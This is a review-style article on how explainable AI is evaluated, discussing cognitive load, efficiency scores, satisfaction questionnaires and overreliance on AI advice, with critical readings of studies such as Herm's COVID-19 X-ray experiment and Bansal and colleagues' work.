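The difficulty of the task may affect cognitive load more than the format of the explanation does. In the master's thesis *Effects of Cognitive Load in Human-AI Requirements Engineering* (Shivamurthy Praveen and Sasvihalli, 2025), 61 people prioritised work on software using bar charts, short texts or confidence scores. Task complexity consistently affected their load, while format had no clear effect. In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023), the type of explanation did affect load among 271 prospective physicians. These findings are compatible if load depends on the information an explanation contains,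 not on whether it comes as a chart or a text.

Expertise could also explain some of the disagreement. A radiologist can already find a tumour on a scan, so marking it may save little effort, whereas someone new to an egg cooker needs more help. But none of these experiments compared experts and novices on the same task.

Older clinicians in the breast cancer study reported less mental demand, which is some evidence about the effect of experience. But the published p-value is below one in a trillion, which is implausibly small for 28 people. The analysis probably treated several ratings from each clinician as if they came from different people.

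Finally, the results may be more alike than they appear from the significance tests. The clinicians' mental demand fell by at most 0.18 on a scale with a range of four points, equivalent to 4.5 points out of 100, compared with 6.2 out of 100 for the egg cooker. The egg cooker study had more than seven times as many participants, so it was much more likely to detect a change that small.

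## How are success, time and effort combined into one measure of efficiency?

ISO defines efficiency as the resources used in relation to the results achieved, so an evaluator has to relate task success to time and mental effort. The simplest way is to divide success by time. Another is to convert all the measures to a common scale and subtract time and effort from success. Either way, the result depends on how much time or effort the formula equates with a correct answer.

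### Correct answers per minute

Suppose a careful loan officer decides 20 files in 40 minutes and gets 18 right, which is 0.45 correct decisions per minute. A colleague who spends ten seconds on each file and decides it by tossing a coin gets about 10 right in 3 minutes 20 seconds, or 3 per minute. By this measure, the colleague looks almost seven times as efficient.

Psychologists often use a version called the inverse efficiency score, which divides the average time for correct answers by the proportion of answers that are correct. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* gives the example of someone who takes 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time, which gives a score of 1,000 milliseconds. Lower scores are better, and the coin-tosser still scores better than the careful officer, at 20 seconds against 133 (assuming her correct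 answers took the average two minutes).

*A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* reports that, in experiments on people's sense of number, this score mostly reflected time and was a poor guide to accuracy. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* compares experts and novices on a score that gives speed and accuracy equal weight, which replaced the planned measure of correct answers per second.

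Dividing by effort is even harder to justify, because effort ratings such as NASA-TLX scores can't show that one task took twice as much effort as another.

### Putting the measures on one scale

The usual alternative starts with z scores, which show how far a result is from the average, measured in standard deviations. (The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of the results from their average.)

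z = (result − average) / standard deviation

If officers average 70% correct with a standard deviation of 10 points, an officer who gets 80% has a z score of +1. If they average 3 minutes per file with a standard deviation of 1 minute, an officer who takes 2 minutes has a z score of −1. Accuracy and time are now on the same scale, so an evaluator can subtract the time score from the accuracy score, as the visual search researchers did. An officer with both results would score 1 − (−1) = 2.

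But z scores only compare people or charts within one study. They always average zero, so if a bank tests three poor charts, at least one will normally score above average.

The spread of the results also determines how much accuracy makes up for extra time. In this example, 10 points of accuracy make up for 1 extra minute. If the bank repeats the test with a more mixed group whose times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, 10 points will make up for 2 extra minutes, even though the costs of an officer's time and a bad loan are the same as before.

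### The mental efficiency score

In *The Efficiency of Instructional Conditions*, Paas and van Merriënboer (1993) introduced a score that measures performance relative to mental effort. They developed it to compare ways of teaching.

Mental efficiency = (z performance − z effort) / √2

On a graph with effort on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, a diagonal line marks the points where the two z scores are equal. The formula divides by √2 to give each point's distance from that line, which is positive for points above it. This division doesn't change the ranking.

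Suppose a bank tests four charts. Accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and effort averages 5 on the nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Chart | Correct | Effort | z performance | z effort | Mental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 3.5 | +1 | −1 | +1.41 |
| B | 80% | 6.5 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 3.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 60% | 6.5 | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

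Charts B and C both score zero, although officers using C make twice as many mistakes. The score alone doesn't show whether officers worked hard and did well or made little effort and did badly.

Tuovinen and Paas (2004), in *Exploring Multidimensional Approaches to the Efficiency of Instructional Conditions*, added a third measure. It is easy to assume that this was time, but it was a second effort rating. Their score combines test performance with the effort of learning and the effort of taking the test:

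Efficiency = (z performance − z learning effort − z test effort) / √3

This measure could suit a global explanation that officers study once and then apply. If a briefing on how the AI works is hard to read (+1) but makes later decisions more accurate (+1) and easier (−1), it scores (1 − 1 + 1) / √3 = 0.58. The measure fits the loan officer's chart less well, because she reads the chart while deciding, so there is no separate learning stage.

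Heinonen and Hellas (2020), in *Exploring the Instructional Efficiency of Representation and Engagement in Online Learning Materials*, used this formula with 123 students on a programming course. In a lesson on hash tables, a way of storing data, one group read plain text built on everyday analogies. They averaged 2.88 out of 3 on the test and had an efficiency of 0.75. A group who also saw pictures averaged 3.00 but had an efficiency of only 0.64, because they reported more effort. In a second lesson, on a less familiar topic, efficiency was −0.27 for text alone and −0.74 for text with pictures. The differences between formats were not statistically significant within either lesson, but the change in their pattern from one lesson to the other was (p = 0.002). An efficiency score is therefore specific to a combination of format, task and group of people, much as usability is in the ISO definition.

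An evaluator could replace one of the effort ratings with time. The formula would then be (z performance − z effort − z time) / √3. A chart that improved officers' accuracy (+1) and reduced their effort (−1) but increased the time they took (+1) would also score 0.58.

Educational psychologists disagree about how well such scores measure efficiency. *Cognitive load measurement as a means to advance cognitive load theory* (2003) describes performance and load together as a reliable estimate of the mental efficiency of teaching methods. But *Cognitive efficiency* (2012) found that the z-score method and a rival, the likelihood model, gave uncorrelated scores on the same data. Either at least one of the methods does not measure what its users mean by efficiency, or users of the two methods mean different things by the word.

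### Diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays

Herm's study is the most detailed use of mental efficiency on AI explanations. Herm recruited 271 medical students online to judge whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, and analysed the answers of 246 after removing careless ones. The AI, a neural network, had classified 96% of its test images correctly.

Each student judged six X-rays, one without an explanation and one with each of five kinds:

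- "why" marked the areas of the image that mattered to the AI's output, a form of feature attribution
- "why-not" showed why the AI had not given the other diagnosis
- "what-else" showed similar X-rays
- "how-to" was a counterfactual explanation
- "how" was a global explanation of the AI's workings.

After each X-ray, students rated their mental effort from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows the published accuracy divided by the published average time.

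| Explanation | Correct | Average time (seconds) | Median effort | Published mental efficiency | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 72.6 | 6 | −0.34 | 0.40 |
| How | 55% | 51.7 | 5 | −0.15 | 0.63 |
| How-to | 65% | 49.8 | 5 | −0.11 | 0.78 |
| What-else | 68% | 60.1 | 4 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Why-not | 81% | 38.9 | 3 | 0.23 | 1.25 |
| Why | 87% | 34.5 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.51 |

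Students were right far more often with "why" explanations than with no explanation, and they needed less than half the time and much less effort. Herm concludes that explanations reduce cognitive load and that local explanations are the most efficient. The conclusion about local explanations is too broad, because Herm also classes "how-to" explanations as local, and they scored below zero.

### A formula that can reward slow mistakes

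Herm wanted the score to include time as well as effort. The printed formula reverses the z score for time, so that a positive number means fast, and then multiplies it by performance:

Mental efficiency = (z performance × reversed z time − z effort) / √2

Multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. The table shows the result when effort is average (z = 0), and the sum that adding the two numbers would have given.

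| Result | z performance | Reversed z time | Score as printed | Score if added, divided by √3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and fast | +1 | +1 | +0.71 | +1.15 |
| Accurate but slow | +1 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Inaccurate but fast | −1 | +1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Inaccurate and slow | −1 | −1 | +0.71 | −1.15 |

As printed, the formula gives a slow, inaccurate student the same score as a fast, accurate one, and a better score than a student who is accurate but slow. Students who take exactly the average time all get the same score, however accurate they are.

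The published scores suggest that this is not a misprint. If Herm had only added and subtracted z scores, the average over all the answers would be zero. Each condition has 246 answers, so the six published averages should also add up to zero, give or take 0.03 for rounding, but they add up to −0.11. Herm either multiplied, as printed, or standardised the results in a way the paper doesn't describe. The individual answers would be needed to tell which.

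The mistake, if it is one, has little effect on the main result. Any sensible formula would rank "why" explanations first, "why-not" explanations second and no explanations last, because they came in that order on each of accuracy, time and effort.

### Does less effort lead to more correct answers?

Herm also reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and success (p = 0.024), and takes it as support for the hypothesis that less effort leads to better performance. The correlation appears to have been calculated from only seven points, the share of correct answers at each of the seven levels of effort. A rank correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.024 with seven points, whereas with all 1,476 answers the p-value would be extremely close to zero.

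Grouping answers like this hides most of the variation between people, so the correlation is a poor guide to how well an effort rating predicts whether a particular student is right. The grouping also gives the level with 46 answers as much weight as the one with 346.

Even a strong correlation between individual answers would not show that low effort causes success. The "why" explanation may have made the task feel easy and, separately, revealed the answer. Students who reported "extremely low" effort were also not the most accurate. Herm suggests that this could be due to chance, because there were few answers, or that people get careless when a task takes too little effort.

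### The explanation or the advice?

Students without an explanation were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They probably didn't see the AI's diagnosis, because copying such an accurate AI should have raised their score well above that. But the explanations could reveal the diagnosis. If an image shows why the AI rejected "healthy", the student knows that it chose "COVID-19".

Herm describes no baseline in which participants saw only the AI's prediction, so we can't tell how much of the 38-point gain with "why" explanations came from the explanations rather than the prediction itself. The reductions in time and effort are also hard to attribute, since copying a predicted answer is quick and easy.

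*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examines two earlier experiments and estimates that the best possible use of the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone. The tasks were different, so these estimates don't limit how much explanations could help with X-rays, but they make it less likely that the explanation alone added 38 points.

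In an earlier experiment that kept the advice the same, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 machine-learning students to check an AI's claims that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students always saw the AI's confidence and five facts about the person. For some cases they also saw a feature attribution from SHAP, a popular program that calculates how much each fact contributed to the AI's claim.

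The students were right 61% of the time with SHAP and 59% without it, and rated their effort at 4.81 and 4.74 out of 9, respectively. Weerts and colleagues also tested whether the results were close enough to count as equivalent, and concluded that any difference was smaller than 5 percentage points in accuracy and half a point in effort.

The result for effort is weaker than it looks because the researchers left out two of the five cases with SHAP, which students had found significantly easier than the others. These may have been the cases where the explanation saved effort. In the accuracy test, students judged each case without SHAP first and may simply have stuck to their answers. They also had only five facts to consider, which left little for an explanation to simplify. Still, Herm cites this experiment as consistent with the low effort ratings for "why" explanations, which is hard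 to reconcile with a finding of no meaningful difference.

### What does a long time mean?

Every formula that includes time counts a slower answer as less efficient. But an officer may spend three minutes on a chart because she can't follow it, or because she has noticed something odd and is checking it against the payslips. A quick decision may mean that the chart was clear or that she accepted "reject" without reading further.

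Accuracy helps separate these possibilities. In Herm's experiment, students without an explanation took the longest and did no better than chance, so they were probably searching the X-rays without knowing what to look for. The short times with "why" explanations are harder to interpret. Herm suspects that students relied too much on the simpler explanations, but did not measure reliance or test whether students could spot a wrong diagnosis.

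A better test would include some wrong outputs and report the times for them separately. Suppose the AI is wrong about one file in ten. One officer spends 35 seconds on every file. Another spends 30 seconds on each file the AI gets right and 90 seconds on the one it gets wrong. Their averages are 35 and 36 seconds, so they would count as almost equally fast in an efficiency score, although only the second officer slows down when she should. Her decisions would then show whether the extra minute helped her catch the error.

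Clinicians in the breast cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues similarly slowed down when the AI's confidence in its diagnosis was lower. Their efficiency score would fall as a result unless they also became more accurate.

The design of a study can add time too, as the compulsory explanations did in the loan chatbot experiment. If a few people leave their screens during a task, the average time will rise even if nobody found the explanation confusing.

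### When is one number enough?

A combined score matters only when each explanation is better on some measures and worse on others, and the choice of formula can then determine which one ranks higher. In Herm's experiment, the "why" explanation was better on every measure, so choosing it didn't require a combined score.

For Herm's explanations, published mental efficiency puts "what-else" slightly ahead of "how-to", while correct answers per minute puts "how-to" ahead. The separate figures are more useful. Students with "what-else" took about 10 seconds longer per X-ray than those with "how-to", but got about 3 more right in every 100, with a median effort one point lower. A hospital can then judge whether 3 more correct diagnoses per 100 X-rays are worth 17 more minutes of staff time. However, the difference in accuracy comes from only seven answers out of 246 and could easily be chance.

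Using z scores would set how much accuracy a second is worth to the hospital without anyone having decided it. Judging by the published figures, the standard deviation was about 47 percentage points for accuracy (each answer is either right or wrong) and about 22 seconds for time. Subtracting one z score from the other would therefore treat each second as worth about 2 percentage points of accuracy, a rate hardly any doctor would accept for diagnosing COVID-19.

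A combined score is justified when the people who bear the costs can decide in advance how much a minute and a wrong decision are each worth. Suppose an officer's time costs the bank 60 cents a minute and a wrong decision costs it 200 euros on average. If the chart adds two minutes to each file and cuts wrong decisions from 20% to 18%, it costs 1.20 euros and saves 4 euros per file. The chart would lose money if a wrong decision cost less than 60 euros. Unlike a z score, this result doesn't depend on which other charts were in the test.

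A combined z score can still be a reasonable way to pick a few designs out of twenty for a proper test, as long as the evaluator also publishes the separate measures that make it up. *Conceptions of Efficiency* (2010), which reviews three ways to calculate efficiency, likewise recommends using several measures in the same study.

Mental effort is the hardest component to express in money. The bank could estimate the cost of mistakes and resignations caused by officers' tiredness, but until it does, it should keep effort ratings out of the combined measure. Evaluators should also keep time and success separate if combining them would let time saved by the bank offset wrong refusals, because those refusals harm the applicants.

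## How is satisfaction measured, and does it match performance?

Researchers measure satisfaction by asking people to rate an explanation or the system it belongs to. In general usability studies, more satisfied people tend to perform better, but the link is weak. People can also feel that they understand an AI but do badly when tested on it.

### Rating the explanation

ISO's definition of satisfaction includes physical, cognitive and emotional responses, but researchers who study explanations often measure something narrower. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the AI or whatever else is being explained. A loan officer who feels she understands the AI but hates defending its refusals would be satisfied under this definition, though perhaps not under ISO's.

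The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The statements cover understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. None covers physical comfort or whether the explanation met the user's expectations.

All eight statements are about the explanation, but six refer to how the software works. Those six suit a global explanation better than the officer's chart, which concerns one application. She could reasonably disagree that the chart shows how the software works and still find it useful for that application.

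The evidence for the scale is thin. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues dropped one statement that many of these people found confusing. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, so answers to its statements tended to be consistent with each other.

Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of topics such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.08). The published scale has eight ratings of up to 5, which can't total more than 40, so the participants must have used a different version. The bad explanations also contained irrelevant details and false statements, which made them easy to spot. Hoffman and colleagues did not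 test whether people who rated an explanation higher had understood more.

### Rating causes, data and display together

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) adapts the ISO definition more directly. It defines "causability" in the same wording, but replaces the user's goals with a specified level of causal understanding that the explanation should help the user reach. Measuring effectiveness in this sense would require testing what the user understood, but the paper's System Causability Scale collects only opinions.

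The scale has ten statements, again rated from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50. In one example, a doctor's ratings of a calculator that estimates heart disease risk added up to 43, giving a score of 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2, and someone who is neutral about every statement scores 0.6, which readers could easily mistake for mild approval.

Some statements concern the explanation, while others concern the data or the display, such as whether the user could change the level of detail. One is about whether the explanations helped the user understand causality. A loan officer could agree with this statement because the chart shows that a recent job change pushed the AI towards "reject", but that doesn't mean changing jobs causes people to default. Holzinger and colleagues note that most successful AI models rely on correlations, not causes.

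Researchers have used the scale mainly in medicine. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the perspective of Italian end-users* (2025), which introduces an Italian translation, describes a study in which 11 pathologists rated a tool that predicts the course of tongue cancer. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and laypeople rated explanations based on concepts people would recognise. Explanations seemed to make people feel they understood causality better, but the differences between groups were small. People who intervened in the AI's reasoning gave lower ratings on several statements, including whether they had understood the explanations. Perhaps working with the concepts showed them what they had missed, though the ratings aren't enough to confirm that.

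### Rating the whole system

The System Usability Scale is much older and concerns the system as a whole. *SUS* (Brooke, 1995) describes its development at the computer company Digital Equipment. Twenty employees rated one very easy program and one nearly impossible program on 50 statements. Brooke kept ten statements that drew extreme answers, five favourable to the system and five unfavourable, so that people would have to read each one.

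A favourable statement scores the answer minus 1, and an unfavourable one scores 5 minus the answer. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. The table shows Brooke's example, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Answer (1–5) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 5 | 4 |
| 2. It is unnecessarily complex | 4 | 1 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 2 | 1 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
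| 5. Its functions are well integrated | 2 | 1 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 2 | 1 |
| 8. It is very cumbersome | 4 | 1 |
| 9. I felt very confident using it | 5 | 4 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 22 |

The score is 22 × 2.5 = 55, which is not a percentage. It is below the average, which Holzinger and colleagues put at about 68.

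The person in the example found the system complex and cumbersome but felt very confident using it. That confidence contributed 10 of the 55 points. A loan officer who felt just as confident would add the same 10 points to her score even if most of her decisions were wrong.

The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) records that Brooke's original paper reported no formal test of the scale's reliability or validity. Later researchers tested its reliability, and Holzinger and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.91 for eight of the statements and 0.70 for the two about learning to use the system.

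The scale is a poor choice for judging an explanation unless everything else about the system stays the same, because an officer who gives a low rating may be annoyed by a slow login page. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and found that researchers often don't evaluate the explanation separately from the rest of the system.

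Brooke also warns that scores for individual statements aren't meaningful on their own. Sovrano and Vitali's finding that people thought the clickable loan explanation was more cumbersome rests on the score for a single statement, which weakens it.

### Feeling that you understand

An officer can like a chart without thinking she understands the AI, or think she understands it and be wrong. Satisfaction and felt understanding are both opinions, so to measure actual understanding, a researcher has to give her a task, such as predicting the AI's output for a new applicant.

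Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand complicated things such as bicycles and tides, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. People often lower their estimate after trying to explain these things. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of an AI produce the same illusion.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red and blue shading, calculated with SHAP, showed which facts raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 took part online without it. Participants rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at several points during the study.

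| When they gave the rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to choose which of five ranges the AI's estimate would fall into, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three requests. Someone guessing at random would average about 1.9 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). Supervised participants averaged 2.85 and online participants 2.66.

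People's ratings fell significantly after they saw the test results, but not after they only took the test. The online group ended up less sure of their understanding than before they saw any explanations.

The test was quite strict, however. People's answers were off by just over one range on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of different facts. Someone could truthfully give that rating and still choose the wrong range. Nobody took a test before seeing the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved actual understanding.

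People's sense that they understand an explanation is sometimes accurate. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compares four kinds of explanation. When people found an explanation easy, they were better at answering questions about what it stated, but they were also more likely to draw false conclusions about what it left out. For example, a loan officer might correctly read that debt was the main reason for a refusal, but wrongly assume that the AI would accept the applicant if she paid it off.

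Participants in the same study found counterfactual explanations harder to understand and not detailed enough. Yet counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, so a designer who chose explanations by ratings alone might have rejected them.

Written explanations can have similar problems. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people struggled to use them to work out the limits of an AI that answers questions about images, even in a simple case.

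### Do the three parts of usability move together?

Usability researchers have argued for decades about whether satisfaction follows performance closely enough for a quick questionnaire to replace a longer test. Nielsen and Levy examined 57 studies and found that people preferred the interface they performed better with in about three-quarters of cases. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in the data they analysed, and recommended measuring all three.

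Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, reanalyzed the raw data from 73 studies. They scored every measure so that a higher score meant a better result. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

| Pair of measures | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.247 | 6% |
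| Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.196 | 4% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.164 | 3% |

These links are weak but fairly consistent. The correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction was positive in 86% of studies. In the studies that recorded preferences, people made errors about 13% of the time with the interface they preferred and 18% with the others.

People's opinions of their own accuracy had an average correlation of 0.22 with their actual accuracy. Hornbæk and Law call this negligible because it was not significantly different from zero. But the average comes from only six studies and is higher than the overall correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction, so a modest link is still quite possible.

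Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found stronger links in 90 usability tests, mostly from industry. Task completion had a correlation of 0.51 with satisfaction ratings given after each task, but only 0.24 with a single rating given at the end of the session. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers averaged the results. When both correlations are calculated from each person's average, they are 0.42 and 0.24. Asking after each task still seems better, and is easy to do after each loan file.

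But most of the tasks Sauro and Lewis studied were like submitting an expense report, where people can usually tell whether they have succeeded. A loan officer who refuses a good applicant gets no such signal, so her satisfaction is less likely to reflect her mistake. The correlation between satisfaction and accuracy is therefore probably weaker than 0.42 for decisions like hers, although nobody has combined the explanation studies in the same way to check.

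Individual experiments on explanations give mixed results. In Buçinca and colleagues' real-decision experiment, most people preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the example photographs. In Sovrano and Vitali's loan experiments, students preferred the tool that produced the higher quiz scores, but paid participants, if anything, liked it slightly less than the alternative.

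### What a satisfaction score is good for

Satisfaction is worth measuring even if it doesn't predict performance, because it is part of usability under the ISO definition. A chart that officers find unpleasant is therefore less usable than an equally accurate one that they like. Their satisfaction also matters because they have to look at the chart forty times a day.

Another reason to measure satisfaction is that an officer who dislikes a chart may stop opening it, and then it can't improve her decisions. An experiment can miss this problem if participants have to look at the explanations, as they did in He and colleagues' chatbot study. The glossary entry *satisfaction*, from an introduction to human-computer interaction, adds that satisfied workers are more productive, though it cites no evidence.

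A satisfaction score alone can support a claim about how particular people felt about using a particular explanation or system. If a bank's officers each try two charts, in varied order, and clearly prefer one, the bank has a good reason to choose it, provided they decide equally well with both. The score can't show that they decide equally well, that they understand the AI, or that they will keep using the chart after the trial, although it may be a useful early sign of continued use.

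A low score doesn't prove that an explanation has failed, either. After the test, Chromik and colleagues showed participants the AI's actual estimates next to their own answers, along with the SHAP explanations. Participants then gave their understanding its lowest rating of the session, even though they probably knew more about the AI than they had before.

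## Can an explanation be easy to use and still lead to wrong decisions?

An explanation can be clear, quick to read and well liked, and still make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Average task success can hide this because the AI is right about most of the cases in a typical study, so a small gain on those cases can outweigh a large loss on the cases it gets wrong.

### How the average hides the harm

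Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with the help of an AI whose predictions are right for 80 of them. The table compares her decisions when she sees only the predictions with her decisions when she also sees explanations.

| | Predictions only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs she follows | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs she overrides | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 78 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
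| Underreliance | 8 / 80 = 10% | 2 / 80 = 2.5% |
| Overreliance | 14 / 20 = 70% | 18 / 20 = 90% |

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the percentage of wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting the AI's output when it is right.

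With explanations, the officer makes two more correct decisions, but she catches 10% of the AI's errors, down from 30%. She now agrees with the AI on 96 files instead of 86, and she gets exactly as many right as she would by copying it every time.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the mistakes cost. The explanations prevent six wrong overrides but let four more of the AI's errors through. The bank gains if every mistake costs the same, but loses if an AI error that gets through costs more than 1.5 times as much as a wrong override. That could happen if the AI's errors fall mainly on one group, such as self-employed applicants, who would then face the same mistake at every bank that uses the system.

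Whether explanations help the officer also depends on the AI staying as accurate as it was in the test. Suppose she keeps following right outputs and overriding wrong ones at the same rates. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, her success rate is 0.90*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*) with predictions only and 0.975*a* + 0.10(1 − *a*) with explanations. The two rates are equal when the AI is right about 73% of the time. If a recession cut its accuracy to 60%, she would get 66% of cases right with predictions only and 62.5% with explanations.

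The overreliance rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that people agree with, doesn't measure how much the AI influenced them. In a yes-or-no task, an officer who ignores the AI and tosses a coin will on average agree with half of its wrong outputs, so her overreliance rate is 50%. To measure the AI's influence, a researcher also needs to know what people would have decided without it.

A high rate doesn't always mean bad judgement, either. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes between grading reliance by its outcome and by the person's strategy. An officer who follows a very accurate AI on a file with no warning signs has a sensible strategy, even if the output turns out to be wrong.

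### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) tested whether explanations help people and AI correct each other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. If the AI had been much more accurate, explanations could have raised people's scores just by persuading them to copy its answers.

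Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had prepared using a textbook.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks.

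These averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better with explanations when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes about books. Since participants learned after each case whether they had been right, they may have come to trust the AI less.

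The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. People who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer themselves. This design also gives no warning when the AI is confident but wrong. Such mistakes can be persuasive, as they were in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

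When a researcher chose the highlighted phrases in the beer reviews, 53% of people found the explanations helpful, compared with 38% when the AI chose them, but accuracy did not differ significantly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, people found written explanations helpful particularly when the AI was right or highly confident. Helpfulness ratings may therefore be a poor guide to the cases where people most need to check the AI's answer.

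A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), gives a slightly more favourable result. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). The share of wrong advice they overrode did not change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387).

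### Persuasive explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so their explanations could make overreliance worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Each person made 20 judgements about either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

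The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), though the only clearly significant increase came from the neutral explanations, which gave a plain account of the AI's reasons and led people to agree with it more. Reliance declined with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

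Accuracy stayed about the same because people followed more of the AI's wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time, which is close to its accuracy here, following 3 percentage points more of its right predictions would add 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points of accuracy, and following 7 points more of its wrong ones would subtract 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points.

People took longest to decide with the extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations appeared word by word, and timing started only when the text was complete, so the actual extra time was probably larger than measured. The extra time did not make people more accurate, so it is not evidence of careful checking. The researchers had not planned the analyses of time and of wrong predictions in advance, and times varied a lot between people.

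### Seeing the model but missing the mistake

People can also overlook an error even when an explanation gives them everything they need to find it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some people saw how the model calculated each price, and others did not. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments, with almost identical predictions.

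In the first experiment, people who saw how the two-fact model calculated its output were the best at predicting that output, so by that measure it was the easiest model to understand. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its calculation, even though everyone would have done better by copying the model.

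The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who saw the calculation could have noticed this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who didn't see the calculation.

The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The researchers invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people without a model valued it lower than people with one. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the researchers found no significant difference in how closely people followed clear and hidden models. The problem may therefore be limited to very unusual cases.

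In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw its calculation were no longer worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, some people saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the calculation essentially disappeared.

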